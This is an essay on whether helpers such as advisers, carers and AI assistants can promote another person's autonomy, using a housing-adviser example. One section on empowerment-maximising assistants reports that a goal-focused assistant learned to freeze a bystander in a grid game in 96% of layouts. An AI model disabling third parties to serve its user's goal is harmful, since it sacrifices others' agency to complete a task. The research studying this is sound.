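# Can Helpers Promote Autonomy? Minimal Free Agency, Fuller Self-Government and the Limits of Assistance

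## What does it mean to aim at someone's autonomy?

Autonomy means self-government. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in ancient Greece it described city-states that ruled themselves. People did not widely treat it as a property of persons until the European Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Roughly, an autonomous person directs her own life for her own reasons, and nobody else directs it for her. Philosophers disagree about most of what goes beyond this rough idea, including how much autonomy an ordinary adult has and how far it depends on what goes on in her head.

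The disagreement has practical consequences because many people try to give others more autonomy. Teachers, doctors, social workers and aid agencies commonly say that they want to help people help themselves. Oxfam has called this its main aim, and in 1949 President Truman described American aid to poor countries in nearly the same words. *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman 2025) gives both examples and explains why the aim is harder to carry out than it sounds. Here, a *helper* is any person, institution or machine that acts in order to benefit someone else, and a *recipient* is the person the helper tries to benefit.

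### Welfare, wishes and autonomy

A helper can have several different aims, as the following case shows. Ana has just left a household in which her partner decided everything, including where they lived, what they spent and whom she saw. She goes to Ben, a housing adviser. Ben could choose a flat for her, and he would probably choose well, because he knows which buildings are damp and which landlords keep deposits. Or he could ask Ana what she wants and find it. Or he could help her become able to choose, by going through a lease with her, working out what she can afford, and taking her to see several flats without telling her which to prefer.

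If Ben cares only about Ana's welfare, choosing for her looks best, at least in the short run. If he cares about satisfying her wishes, he should give her what she asks for. But if Ana, after years of deferring, says "whichever one you think", he can satisfy her wish perfectly by choosing for her, as her partner used to do. If he cares about her autonomy, he may have to accept that she spends three more weeks in temporary accommodation while she gains confidence, and that she then picks a colder flat than the one he had in mind.

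Wishes and welfare can also diverge for people who are not in Ana's position. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, points out that people rationally care about things such as the state of the planet long after their deaths, and that it is hard to see how getting what they want could benefit them in proportion to how much they care. On Darwall's view, what is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for her *for her sake*, out of sympathetic concern, and she may want something else.

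Darwall also separates both of these from a person's claim to decide. Parents guided only by a small child's welfare may reasonably make her eat broccoli over her protests, but it is objectionable for them to press it on her when she visits in middle age. Darwall thinks the main objection is that they fail to recognise her authority to make the choice. This would hold even if they were right that she would be better off eating it, so it does not depend on the claim that adults do better when left to choose. Similarly, Ben's being right about the damp does not settle whether the decision is his.

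Autonomy and welfare are still related. *Autonomy* (DeGrazia and Millum, 2021) holds that being autonomous might be part of a good life and is useful anyway, since autonomous people tend to be good at spotting and pursuing their own interests. But autonomy is only one contributor to well-being, and someone can be more autonomous than a friend and also more depressed. How a helper ought to treat such cases depends on why autonomy matters. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* limits its discussion to autonomy's contribution to well-being and accepts that, seen this way, autonomy that does not serve the person's interests has no value. A helper who valued autonomy only for that contribution would have no reason to keep pursuing it once it stopped benefiting the recipient.

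### What the word covers

So far "autonomy" has meant at least two things, Ana's ability to choose and her claim to do so. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings: the *capacity* to govern oneself; the *actual condition* of governing oneself, with the virtues that go with it; an *ideal* of character based on that condition; and the *right* to govern oneself, which he modelled on a nation's sovereignty over its territory.

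In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) bases the right to govern oneself on the capacity to do so, which is chiefly the ability to make rational choices. People have this ability in different degrees, but the right requires only a minimum. Above that threshold, a cleverer person is no better qualified to run her own life than anyone else, and her extra ability is, in a phrase Feinberg takes from Daniel Wikler, "simply an unused surplus". The wise and the foolish therefore have the right equally. Those below the threshold, such as newborns and people in a permanent coma, do not have the right, and they do not count as foolish either, because they cannot make even a stupid choice.

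The condition, by contrast, comes in degrees and requires luck. Someone with both the capacity and the right may be another person's slave, too ill to decide anything, or so poor that she depends abjectly on others. Someone else may have every opportunity and govern herself badly, much as a badly run country can still be independent. In Feinberg's terms, Ana had the right to govern herself while she lived with her partner, and presumably enough of the capacity, but she lacked the condition.

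Feinberg's remarks on the ideal of autonomy give helpers a reason not to equate it with independence. He imagines someone who avoids marriage, children, neighbours, debts and promises, and so avoids nearly every claim that others could make on her. This person is very independent but "clearly no paragon", because loyalty, trust and compassion need involvement with other people. Feinberg concludes that voluntary commitments should not count against a person's autonomy unless they accumulate until she loses control of her affairs. So if Ana decides to share a flat with her sister, Ben has no reason to record that as a failure.

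For someone deciding what to do for Ana, the most useful distinction is between *capacity* and *exercise*. Darwall distinguishes the capacity to determine one's conduct from its successful use for every kind of autonomy he discusses. It helps to understand capacity a little more broadly than Feinberg does, to include the surrounding conditions a person needs as well as her abilities. Exercise is actually living autonomously. Ana could have the skills, money, time and a list of decent flats, and still, out of habit, ring her brother and take whatever he picks.

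John Christman draws a related contrast between basic and ideal autonomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025). Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Christman thinks any plausible account of it must include most adults, setting aside those with debilitating pathologies or living under oppressive conditions, because moral and legal responsibility, equal political standing and protection against other people's paternalism depend on it. Ideal autonomy is the achievement of being as authentic as possible and free of influences that manipulate or distort the self. Very few people, if any, have it.

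Neither basic nor ideal autonomy is a very good target for Ben. Now that Ana has left, she probably has basic autonomy already, so he cannot give it to her, and Ben does not have ideal autonomy either. Most of what helpers hope for seems to lie between the two, and two terms mark a lower and a higher point in that range. *Minimal free agency* is being able to form aims, choose among real options and act on the choice without anyone or anything preventing it. It requires real options, whereas Christman's basic autonomy is mainly a kind of standing. *Fuller autonomy*, which need not be perfect, is governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own, together with any further conditions a particular theory sets.

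A helper also has to know whether the aim is autonomy over one choice or over a life. Christman's example is the addicted smoker, who may be autonomous in general yet unable to control her smoking. DeGrazia and Millum similarly distinguish autonomous agents from autonomous actions. On their account, roughly, a person acts autonomously when she acts intentionally, with sufficient understanding and sufficient freedom from controlling influences, and when she decided, or could have decided, in light of her own values whether to do so. An autonomous agent can fail to meet these conditions while drugged or furious.

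DeGrazia and Millum also describe a view, common in bioethics, on which even the capacity varies from one kind of decision to another. For example, when the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health assesses whether a person can consent to research, it tailors the assessment to the particular study. It checks how well she understands the study's risks, benefits and purpose, and how she reasons about taking part. On this view, whether Ana can decide for herself depends on the decision. She might be able to choose a flat this month but not yet able to judge a twenty-year mortgage. The distinction also affects what would count as success for Ben. Ana might choose her flat entirely for her own reasons and then let a new partner decide everything else. Ben would have helped her make one autonomous choice, but her life as a whole might be no more autonomous than before.

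"Autonomy" also has both a moral and a personal sense, and this ambiguity causes trouble because so much of the writing on helping descends from Immanuel Kant. Kant defined autonomy as the will's property of being "a law to itself", whatever the things a person might want are like. An autonomous will gives itself principles that any rational being could accept, and it does not base them on appetite, desire or the hope of happiness. Since these principles are moral laws, philosophers call this *moral autonomy*. *Personal autonomy*, the subject of most of the recent literature, has no such tie to morality. Darwall describes it as determining one's conduct by one's own most cherished values. Those values may be idiosyncratic and, on most accounts, even wicked.

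Kant's autonomous will is independent of contingent facts, such as that Ana likes morning light and wants to live near her sister, but these facts are most of what matters for her personal autonomy. Kantian autonomy is also all or nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every rational being has it simply by being rational, even one who fails to live up to it. So nobody could give Ana more of it, although someone might conceivably help her to live by it. Personal autonomy comes in degrees, so a helper can at least coherently hope to increase it. When Ben says he wants Ana to be more autonomous, he almost certainly means personal autonomy.

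### Respecting and promoting

Even with the target fixed, Ben can take two attitudes towards it. He can *respect* someone's autonomy, treating her choices as limits on what he may do, or *promote* it, acting so that she, or people generally, become more autonomous. DeGrazia and Millum find both attitudes in medicine. Requiring informed consent respects autonomy, since a doctor has to stop when a competent patient refuses a treatment, even one that would do her good. Efforts to help patients make better-informed decisions of their own aim to promote it.

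The difference goes beyond holding back versus joining in, as an example adapted from Darwall shows. Suppose that if Ben overrode Ana's decision, a colleague who saw it would be so shocked that they would refrain from overriding another client's decision in the same way. Whatever Ben does, one client gets her way and one does not. If autonomy were only a good thing to have more of in the world, Ben would have no reason to prefer either course. Reasons to increase autonomy in the world are *agent-neutral*, because they apply to everyone alike and make no essential reference to who is acting. But if Ana has a claim against Ben that he not override her, then he has a reason not to do it *himself*, even though someone else will do the same thing to another client. Respect for autonomy consists largely of such *agent-relative* reasons.

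A helper can have one of the two attitudes without the other. If Ben hands Ana a list of vacancies, wishes her luck and abides by whatever she decides, he respects her autonomy but may do nothing to promote it. It is less clear what he should do if promoting her autonomy seems to require overruling her. *Respecting and Promoting Patient Autonomy in Research, End-of-Life Care, and Chronic Illness* proposes that doctors treat promoting a patient's autonomy as part of their duty to do the patient good. The old conflict between beneficence and autonomy would then become a conflict between promoting autonomy and respecting it.

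### The puzzle

Respecting autonomy may be difficult in practice, but nobody doubts that it is possible. Ellerman collects several philosophers of education who found the idea of promoting it paradoxical. Leonard Nelson, a Kantian, observed that education aims to produce a person who does not let outside influences determine what she does, and asked how a teacher, who is an outside influence, could do that. Gilbert Ryle asked how a teacher could "conscript" a pupil "into volunteering", and answered that no teacher can. David Hawkins wrote that teaching aims to affect the very inner processes that nobody can control from outside, because they make up independence and self-control.

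Ellerman generalises the worry from teaching to helping of every kind. An earlier World Bank paper, Ellerman's *Helping people help themselves*, asks how an outsider can assist people in doing something autonomously without overriding or undercutting their autonomy. The bluntest version is a comment Ellerman left on an economist's blog, which The Dish reprinted as *The Fundamental Conundrum* (2011): success in helping lies in the other person's becoming more autonomous, and autonomy is just the sort of thing that would-be helpers cannot supply from outside. Ellerman does not go on to say that helpers should give up. The conclusion he draws is that good help has to be indirect and is rarer than people think. But the same materials suggest a shorter and more discouraging argument:

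1. Whether a person is autonomous depends on her own mental states: what she values, what she believes, and how she makes up her mind.
2. A helper cannot act directly on another person's mental states.
3. So a helper cannot promote another person's autonomy.

If this is right, Ben can choose Ana's flat for her or find the one she asks for, but the aim of making her more autonomous is confused, even if he means it kindly. But "cannot promote" could mean at least three things, and the conclusion differs with each.

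It may mean that other people cannot *constitute* someone's autonomy. A landlord's signature on a lease can make Ana a tenant, because being a tenant partly consists in what the landlord has agreed to. On this reading, nothing Ben does could make Ana self-governing in the same way, because her self-government has to consist of things she does or thinks.

It may mean, more strongly, that other people cannot *cause* someone to be autonomous. On this reading, Ben could explain leases, find money for a deposit and keep his opinions to himself, but if Ana came to run her own life, none of this would have caused it, even indirectly.

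Or it may mean that other people cannot *detect* whether they have succeeded. Ben's help might be decisive without his ever being able to know it. Ana might take the second-floor flat because she likes the light, or because she noticed that Ben seemed to like it. In either case, she signs the same lease and thanks him in the same words.

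## What is the least that free agency requires, and can a helper supply it?

Minimal free agency depends only partly on a person's own mental states, although the argument that nobody can promote another person's autonomy starts from the claim that autonomy depends on them. She forms her aims mainly in her head, but whether she has real options and can act on her choice depends largely on the world around her. If no landlord will accept Ana as a tenant, she cannot rent a flat, however clear she is about what she values.

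### Being left alone and having a choice

The thinnest notion of freedom is being able to do what one wants without anybody interfering. Helpers can often supply it. Ben could help Ana get a court order that keeps her former partner away, or ask her brother to stop ringing letting agents on her behalf. But someone can lack minimal free agency even when nobody interferes with her. Wall discusses Joseph Raz's example of a man who falls into a pit through bad luck and cannot get out, though he has enough food and water to survive. Nobody has forced or tricked him, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because the only choices he has left are trivial.

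It is also not enough that a person gets what she wants. Wall imagines someone who has hardly any options but happens to live the kind of life she wants. Nothing frustrates her, but she has no control over how her life goes. Wall also describes a person who weighs several options and takes the one she thinks best, unaware that it was the only one open to her. When she finds out, she may reasonably feel that her choice lacked something, since autonomy depends partly on what she could have done had she decided differently.

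Economists have reached a similar view. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate called Jill whose favourite career is civil engineering. Economists usually evaluate only what Jill ends up with, so they treat a world in which engineering is the only job open to her as equal to one in which she picks it from a wide range of decent jobs. Foster argues that the wider range gives her more freedom even though she makes the same choice.

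Options are the part of minimal free agency that a helper can most easily supply. When Ben persuades a landlord to accept tenants without a guarantor, Ana has one more flat to choose from. The landlord's willingness is part of what it is for her to have this option, as well as a cause of her having it. So other people can partly constitute a person's minimal free agency.

The origin of an obstacle may matter as well as its size. Suppose a stranger tells you that your car will probably be damaged if you park in a certain spot. You take this as a threat, then learn that he was warning you about building work overhead. Wall asks whether you should now think your parking options are better than you thought. It is hard to see why, since the spot is as risky as before. Still, Wall thinks that unjustified interference makes a person's options somewhat worse than an equally large natural obstacle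 would, because she has to pursue her remaining options in its shadow. But the difference is large only when the interference comes from someone close to her, such as a spouse or an employer. On this view, Ben does more for Ana by stopping her former partner's threats than by removing an impersonal obstacle that closes off the same flats.

Two people can also have the same options and differ greatly in what they can do with them. The blog post *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) discusses two characters Côté invented to make this point. Regina reliably does what she has decided to do, while Willy nearly always acts on the urge of the moment. They are equally free by the classical measures of freedom if their options are identical. Ben could double the number of flats on Willy's list and change very little. He might do better by arranging for the rent to leave Willy's account on payday.

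### Caring as the minimum

A long list of options would also be of little use to someone who cared about nothing. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska puts caring at the centre of what she calls minimal autonomy, an idea she developed partly by thinking about people with Alzheimer's disease. Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, explains the view through a patient called Martha, based on a case Jaworska took from a study by Steven Sabat. Martha is 75 and has had Alzheimer's for five years. She cannot name the day, month or year, and has trouble finding her way around her day centre. But she regularly takes part in research on the disease, and says that "if I can help myself and others, I will". She seems satisfied afterwards, and becomes aggressive when staff turn her away.

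Most theories of autonomy would exclude Martha. They require a person to have reflected on a desire before it counts as her own, for instance by endorsing it or considering how she came to have it, and Martha can no longer do this. Jaworska replies that people can also identify with something through their emotions. On this account, caring about something means having a lasting set of feelings, desires and plans that revolve around it. Hirsch illustrates this with Paul, a three-year-old who is delighted when his hamster comes out and worried when it hides. When the family goes on holiday, he makes his grandmother swear to check the cage every day. Paul sometimes wants sweets in the morning, but he soon forgets about them. Caring about the hamster connects his feelings, desires and plans over time, and Jaworska thinks this makes it more fully his own than a passing want.

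A helper cannot give Martha a concern for research. If she had none, taking her to the laboratory would only be moving her about. But if she does, a helper can supply nearly everything else. The helper can notice what she cares about, remember the appointment, take her to the right room, and explain the consent form in words she can follow. Hirsch argues that carers have a positive duty to give such help, that this duty rests on the value of autonomy, and that concern for Martha's well-being would not be enough to explain it. Staff might still have good reason to stop her from taking part on a bad day.

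In *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism*, Jaworska applies the same idea to Lazaroff, a patient with advanced cancer whom the surgeon Atul Gawande wrote about. Lazaroff chose an operation that his doctors thought unwise and that went against his own professed values. Gawande judged that he "chose badly" and suggested that doctors may be permitted to intervene in such choices. Paternalism looks less objectionable here than usual, because Lazaroff seems to have bypassed his own autonomy before any doctor could override it.

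Jaworska thinks this inference is too quick. People can act against their values and still exercise autonomy, provided the choice comes from something they care about. A man might believe that a peaceful death at home would be best, yet care so much about staying with his son that he chooses surgery with a slim chance of success. If Lazaroff's choice was like this, it may deserve the highest level of protection against paternalism. Jaworska doesn't claim that every choice against one's values comes from caring, but she thinks outsiders should be very cautious before ruling it out. Panic differs from caring because it comes over people suddenly and they can distance themselves from it later. But a frightened patient and a patient who cares deeply about staying alive may say much the same thing to a surgeon.

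So even minimal free agency has an inner part. Jaworska lowers the amount of reasoning a person needs, but the person still needs attachments of their own, which a helper has to find and work with. The rest consists largely of options and the means to use them. Could a helper leave the inner part alone and simply enlarge someone's choices?

### Counting options without knowing what they are for

This would be convenient for Ben, because Ana may not know what she wants after years of deferring to her partner, and if Ben tries to find out, he may end up suggesting an answer. He could avoid this by getting her as many options as possible and letting her choose. Charities that give cash instead of goods use similar reasoning. But Ben then needs a way to tell which of two lists of flats gives her more choice without considering what she wants.

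The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms that such a ranking must satisfy, which *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) sets out in symbols. A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

1. *Indifference.* A set with only one option offers no choice, so all such sets are equal: {x} ~ {y}.
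2. *Monotonicity.* Two different options offer more freedom than one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

If the ranking is also transitive, the axioms imply that A ≽ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B. Nothing else about the options affects the ranking, even though each axiom sounds harmless.

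Four flats, a, b, c and d, show how this happens. Indifference gives {a} ~ {c} and {b} ~ {d}. Adding b to both sides of the first gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}, and adding c to both sides of the second gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. So {a, b} ~ {c, d}, and any two flats offer as much freedom as any other two. Monotonicity gives {a, b} ≻ {a}, and adding c to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}, so three flats always offer more freedom than two. The same steps work for sets of any finite size.

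Pattanaik and Xu called this a "naive principle" rather than recommending it, and the result is better read as a warning about the axioms. One problem is that worthless options count as much as good ones. If Ana has one sound flat and Ben adds another with no roof, Monotonicity implies that she is strictly freer. Gustafsson (2020) suggests a more discriminating condition in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. He argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a set of options has some of that value whenever rational people might differ over which option is best. A choice between a sound flat and a roofless one does not meet this condition.

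Near-identical options also count fully. Suppose that in one situation Ana's only option is flat 31 in a tower block, and in another it is a cottage. By Indifference, these situations are equal. Now add flat 32, which has the same layout and rent as flat 31, to both. By Independence, a choice between flats 31 and 32 is equal to a choice between the cottage and flat 32, though the second is obviously more of a choice. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a rule, described by Ryan, that deals with this by sorting the options into as few groups of similar options as possible and counting the groups. Somebody still has to decide what counts as similar, which is hard without some idea of what matters to the person choosing. A ground-floor flat and an identical one four floors up may be interchangeable for Ana, but not for someone in a wheelchair.

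On Foster's account, Ben can measure only quantity if he has no information about preferences. He could call one list better than another only if it contains everything on the other and something more, but this leaves most pairs unranked. Or he could count the flats, which Foster thinks is profoundly arbitrary. At the other extreme, Ben might know exactly what Ana prefers and judge each list by its best flat, but then the flats she would turn down add nothing to a list's value.

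Most helpers are somewhere in between. Foster's third approach allows for a range of preferences that a person might turn out to have. One list gives her at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best flat is at least as good as the other's under every one of those preferences. If Ben knows that Ana will want either quiet or to be near her sister, but not which, he should find her one flat of each kind. A third flat that is noisy and far from her sister would not increase her effective freedom. Foster notes that Kenneth Arrow's version of this approach, which gives each possible preference a probability, can reduce to counting options if every logically possible preference is equally likely. So counting makes some sense for a helper who knows nothing about the recipient's preferences, but Ben knows something about Ana's.

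### Measuring influence in bits

Computer scientists have a measure with a similar purpose, which they call *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and it measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In symbols, it is the maximum of I(A; S), where A is her action, S is a later state of the world, and the maximum is over all the ways she could distribute her choices among the actions open to her. I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between the two:

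I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns what she did.

Suppose Ana stands in a hall with four doors that lead to four different rooms. If she is equally likely to take any door, an observer who cannot see which one she takes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up. Learning which door she took removes all that uncertainty, so the mutual information between her choice and the room is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. No other pattern of choice gives more, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the four doors lead to only two rooms, two doors to each, she still has four actions, but the observer has at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If each door has its own room again, but a faulty mechanism sends her to a random room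 whichever door she takes, she may well see all four rooms, but her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits because her choice makes no difference to where she ends up.

This improves on simple counting because doors that lead to the same place count only once and unreliable doors count for less. But the calculation leaves out what the rooms contain, so Ana has 2 bits whether the four rooms are good flats or prison cells. With reliable doors, the measure ranks situations by how many distinct outcomes she can bring about, much as Pattanaik and Xu's rule would. It also depends on how finely we describe the world, since two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper count as different outcomes if we include wallpaper in the description.

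### Assistants that aim at empowerment

Several research groups have trained artificial assistants to raise a person's empowerment. These experiments test fairly directly whether a helper can benefit someone without finding out what that person wants.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) uses a variant called *effective empowerment*, which drops the maximum and measures the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. This variant is easier to estimate, but it measures something different. If Ana always takes the first door, her empowerment is 2 bits and her effective empowerment is 0. Her effective empowerment is 0 whether she takes that door from habit or because she has thought hard and knows which room she wants.

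Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in two simple games, with computer programs in place of human players. In one, a simulated person tries to reach a goal on a grid while the assistant moves blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than an earlier empowerment method but eventually did about as well. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, it did much better, and the earlier method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The other game was *Overcooked*, in which players prepare dishes together in a cramped kitchen. Across three kitchens, the new assistant scored about 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 60, 6.0 and 39 for one that tried to infer the person's goals. In one kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the simulated cook had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the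 same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

The results show that a helper can be useful without modelling anyone's goals, at least in a small world where most goals need the same things. Myers and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, and she could eventually reach any of them, then over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well she does on average. The assumption of evenly spread goals resembles the one under which Arrow's version of effective freedom returns to counting options. So the assistant doesn't need to know what this person wants, partly because the proof relies on an assumption about what people might want. Real people's goals are not spread evenly, since almost everyone wants some of the same things, such as shelter.

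*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., October 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types, and reports a test with real people. Its method, Empower, uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of a program is, then trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the next step becomes hard to guess. Routine keystrokes carry little information about how the program will turn out, so a programmer loses little influence if the assistant types them for her, and she reaches the real decisions sooner.

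In a simulation with 554 competition problems, a larger language model played the programmer. When the assistant was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

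Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would rather use the Empower assistant in practice (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant, and later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.91. Both differences were statistically significant. Most participants (61%) also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long.

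This is reasonably good evidence that people like an assistant that finishes the obvious part and then stops. It is weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more control. A merely briefer assistant might have pleased them as much, and the human study did not include one, although in the simulation Empower solved more problems than an assistant limited to ten tokens. For the human study, Ellis and colleagues also report only preferences and keystrokes, which do not show whether anyone wrote a better program or felt it was more their own.

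The method is also hard to extend to a case like Ana's because Empower treats predictable actions as unimportant. That is a fair assumption about routine code, but Ana's most predictable action may be to ring her brother and take whatever he picks. A helper who completed her predictable actions would ring him for her. A settled, well-considered wish to live near her sister would also make her actions predictable, and she might very much want to act on that wish herself.

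### Enlarging one person's choices at another's expense

Options are often scarce. If Ben finds Ana the last cheap flat in the district, somebody else does not get it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a game on a five-by-five grid. An assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues her own goals in the same space. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if her effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 400 layouts at random, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

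| What the assistant could do | Aimed at the user's empowerment | Aimed at the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures around 50% may look more alarming than they are, because the formal definition counts any loss, however small, and an assistant whose effects on the bystander were haphazard might leave her worse off in about half the layouts. The 96% is harder to explain this way. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing her. An assistant that aims at the user's empowerment already assumes in its calculations that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to freeze her.

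Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant learned to leave the box alone because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and moving it would not have helped the user.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues had the assistant account for both people by adding their empowerment figures. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did significantly worse at reaching goals. The two people could also be weighted unequally, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much of the recipient's benefit a helper should give up for other people.

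In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that the usual measure in bits has no clear connection with being able to achieve goals. They instead measure a person's power by her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also does. For each goal, they take the probability that she would attain it if she tried, and square it. They then add up the squares and take the logarithm to base 2. Squaring favours reliability. Ignoring a discount for delay, two flats that Ana could certainly get give her log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Four flats that she has an even chance of getting if she applies give her log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, so the shorter list is better on this measure.

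To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives an extra bit more weight when it goes to someone who has few. With one parameter set to 1 for simplicity, two people with 2 bits each score −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1 together. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, the total is the same but the score falls to about 0.68. This gives a helper a reason to let the trapped bystander out. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to later work. Its helper also has no beliefs about what anyone wants, so a possible goal that nobody has counts as much as one that somebody has built her life around.

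### Why more options can be worse

Myers and colleagues mention a limit of their own approach that is unrelated to scarcity. People often use their freedom to close off options, and a helper who tried to keep as many open as possible would be working against them. For example, a couple who have a child have fewer places they can go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct them from having children for that reason.

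Wall starts from this point to argue against the maxim "more is better". He allows that the maxim could count variety as well as number, and calls the combined score the *robustness* of a set of options. Even so, he thinks a helper should not try to maximise robustness. People lead their lives on their own terms partly by making binding commitments, such as marriage, that leave them with fewer options later. A set of options that included these commitments could not also guarantee the largest possible set at every later time.

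Some additional options do harm even if the person never commits herself to anything. Wall calls an option *enticing* if people tend to take it up once they have it. The extreme case is the Sirens' song, which no sailor in the legend could resist, but many ordinary options have some of the same pull. Someone may know in advance that an option will draw her away from plans that matter to her, and so prefer not to have it. Suppose Ana's former partner offers her a rent-free room in the old house. The offer raises her empowerment by giving her one more place she could live, but she might still think she would be more likely to run her own life if he had never made it.

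Wall therefore judges a set of options by its *quality*, which depends on how well the options serve the person's own outlook and how worthwhile they really are. If nothing in the set engages her, it does not serve her autonomy, however good the options are. Their worth also matters because Wall is concerned with autonomy as part of a good life. Adding a worthless option, such as his example of splitting pebbles on a beach, would normally not improve a good set, although he grants that deliberately turning down a bad option can sometimes enhance a person's autonomy. He also thinks that someone can have an interest in an option that it would be wrong to take. In Bernard Williams's version of Gauguin's life, the painter abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks this option mattered to Gauguin's autonomy, even if he had no claim to it.

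Past choices also affect how much an option matters. Wall describes a man who has organised his whole life around family farming. If the market drives small farms out of business, he may no longer be able to live the life he has chosen, however many other jobs are open to him. For this man, farming is what Wall calls a *vital* option. Suppose he could previously have kept the farm or taken one of three other jobs, and a retraining scheme now offers him eight jobs, none of them in farming. If we measure freedom by counting options, his has doubled, and his empowerment has risen from 2 bits to 3, but he may have lost the only option that mattered to him.

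Lists of basic liberties that everyone needs will not identify vital options, because these differ from person to person. A helper has to know something about the recipient's plans and what she has already put into them. Even then, the helper may not know which new options would be good for her. Wall points out that people have an interest both in carrying out their plans and in being open to new ones, and that some new options entice people because they show them another way to live. If a friend offers Ana a job and a room in another city, Ben may not know whether she would be dropping her plans or improving them by accepting, and Ana may not know either until she has lived there for a while.

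## What do fuller conceptions of autonomy add, and are their conditions all in the mind?

Suppose Ana takes the job and the room in the other city. She has formed an aim, chosen among real options and acted without anyone stopping her, so she has minimal free agency. But she may have gone only because her friend sounded sure, just as she used to go along with her partner. Theories of fuller autonomy are attempts to specify what else must be true for Ana to count as governing the life she leads there.

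In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Christman divides the usual conditions for autonomy into two families. A *competence condition* requires that a person can reason, reflect and control herself well enough. An *authenticity condition* requires that the desires or values she acts on are her own. Many theories include both, and some add conditions about her circumstances or her relations with other people. These added conditions matter because the argument that no helper can promote autonomy starts from the premise that a person's autonomy depends on her own mental states.

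### Endorsing one's desires

Harry Frankfurt built the best-known theory of authenticity on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, explains it with the example of Sharon, a mother who smokes marijuana. Her desire to smoke is a *first-order desire*. She also thinks she would be a better mother if she stopped, so she wants not to have that desire, and this is a *second-order desire*. If she wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. He thinks very young children have no second-order volitions and act on their desires without caring which ones move them.

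Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, imagines suddenly having a desire to kill the son he loves. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, but the desire horrifies him. He concludes that he has no reason at all to fire, not even a weak one that his love for his son outweighs. On his theory, a desire becomes a person's own only when she *identifies* with it, which means accepting it as something she is willing to be moved by. If a desire she has rejected overpowers her anyway, she acts against her will. The theory is at its best in explaining how a desire in a person's own mind can force her to act, which is how an addict who hates her addiction might describe it.

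On Frankfurt's theory, autonomy depends entirely on a person's present state of mind. What counts is which attitudes she now takes responsibility for, whatever caused them, whereas Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls such theories "doubly internalist" because neither the origin of a person's attitudes nor their fit with reality affects whether she is autonomous. On the strictest versions, even an addict who cannot resist the drug governs herself if she does not object to her addiction.

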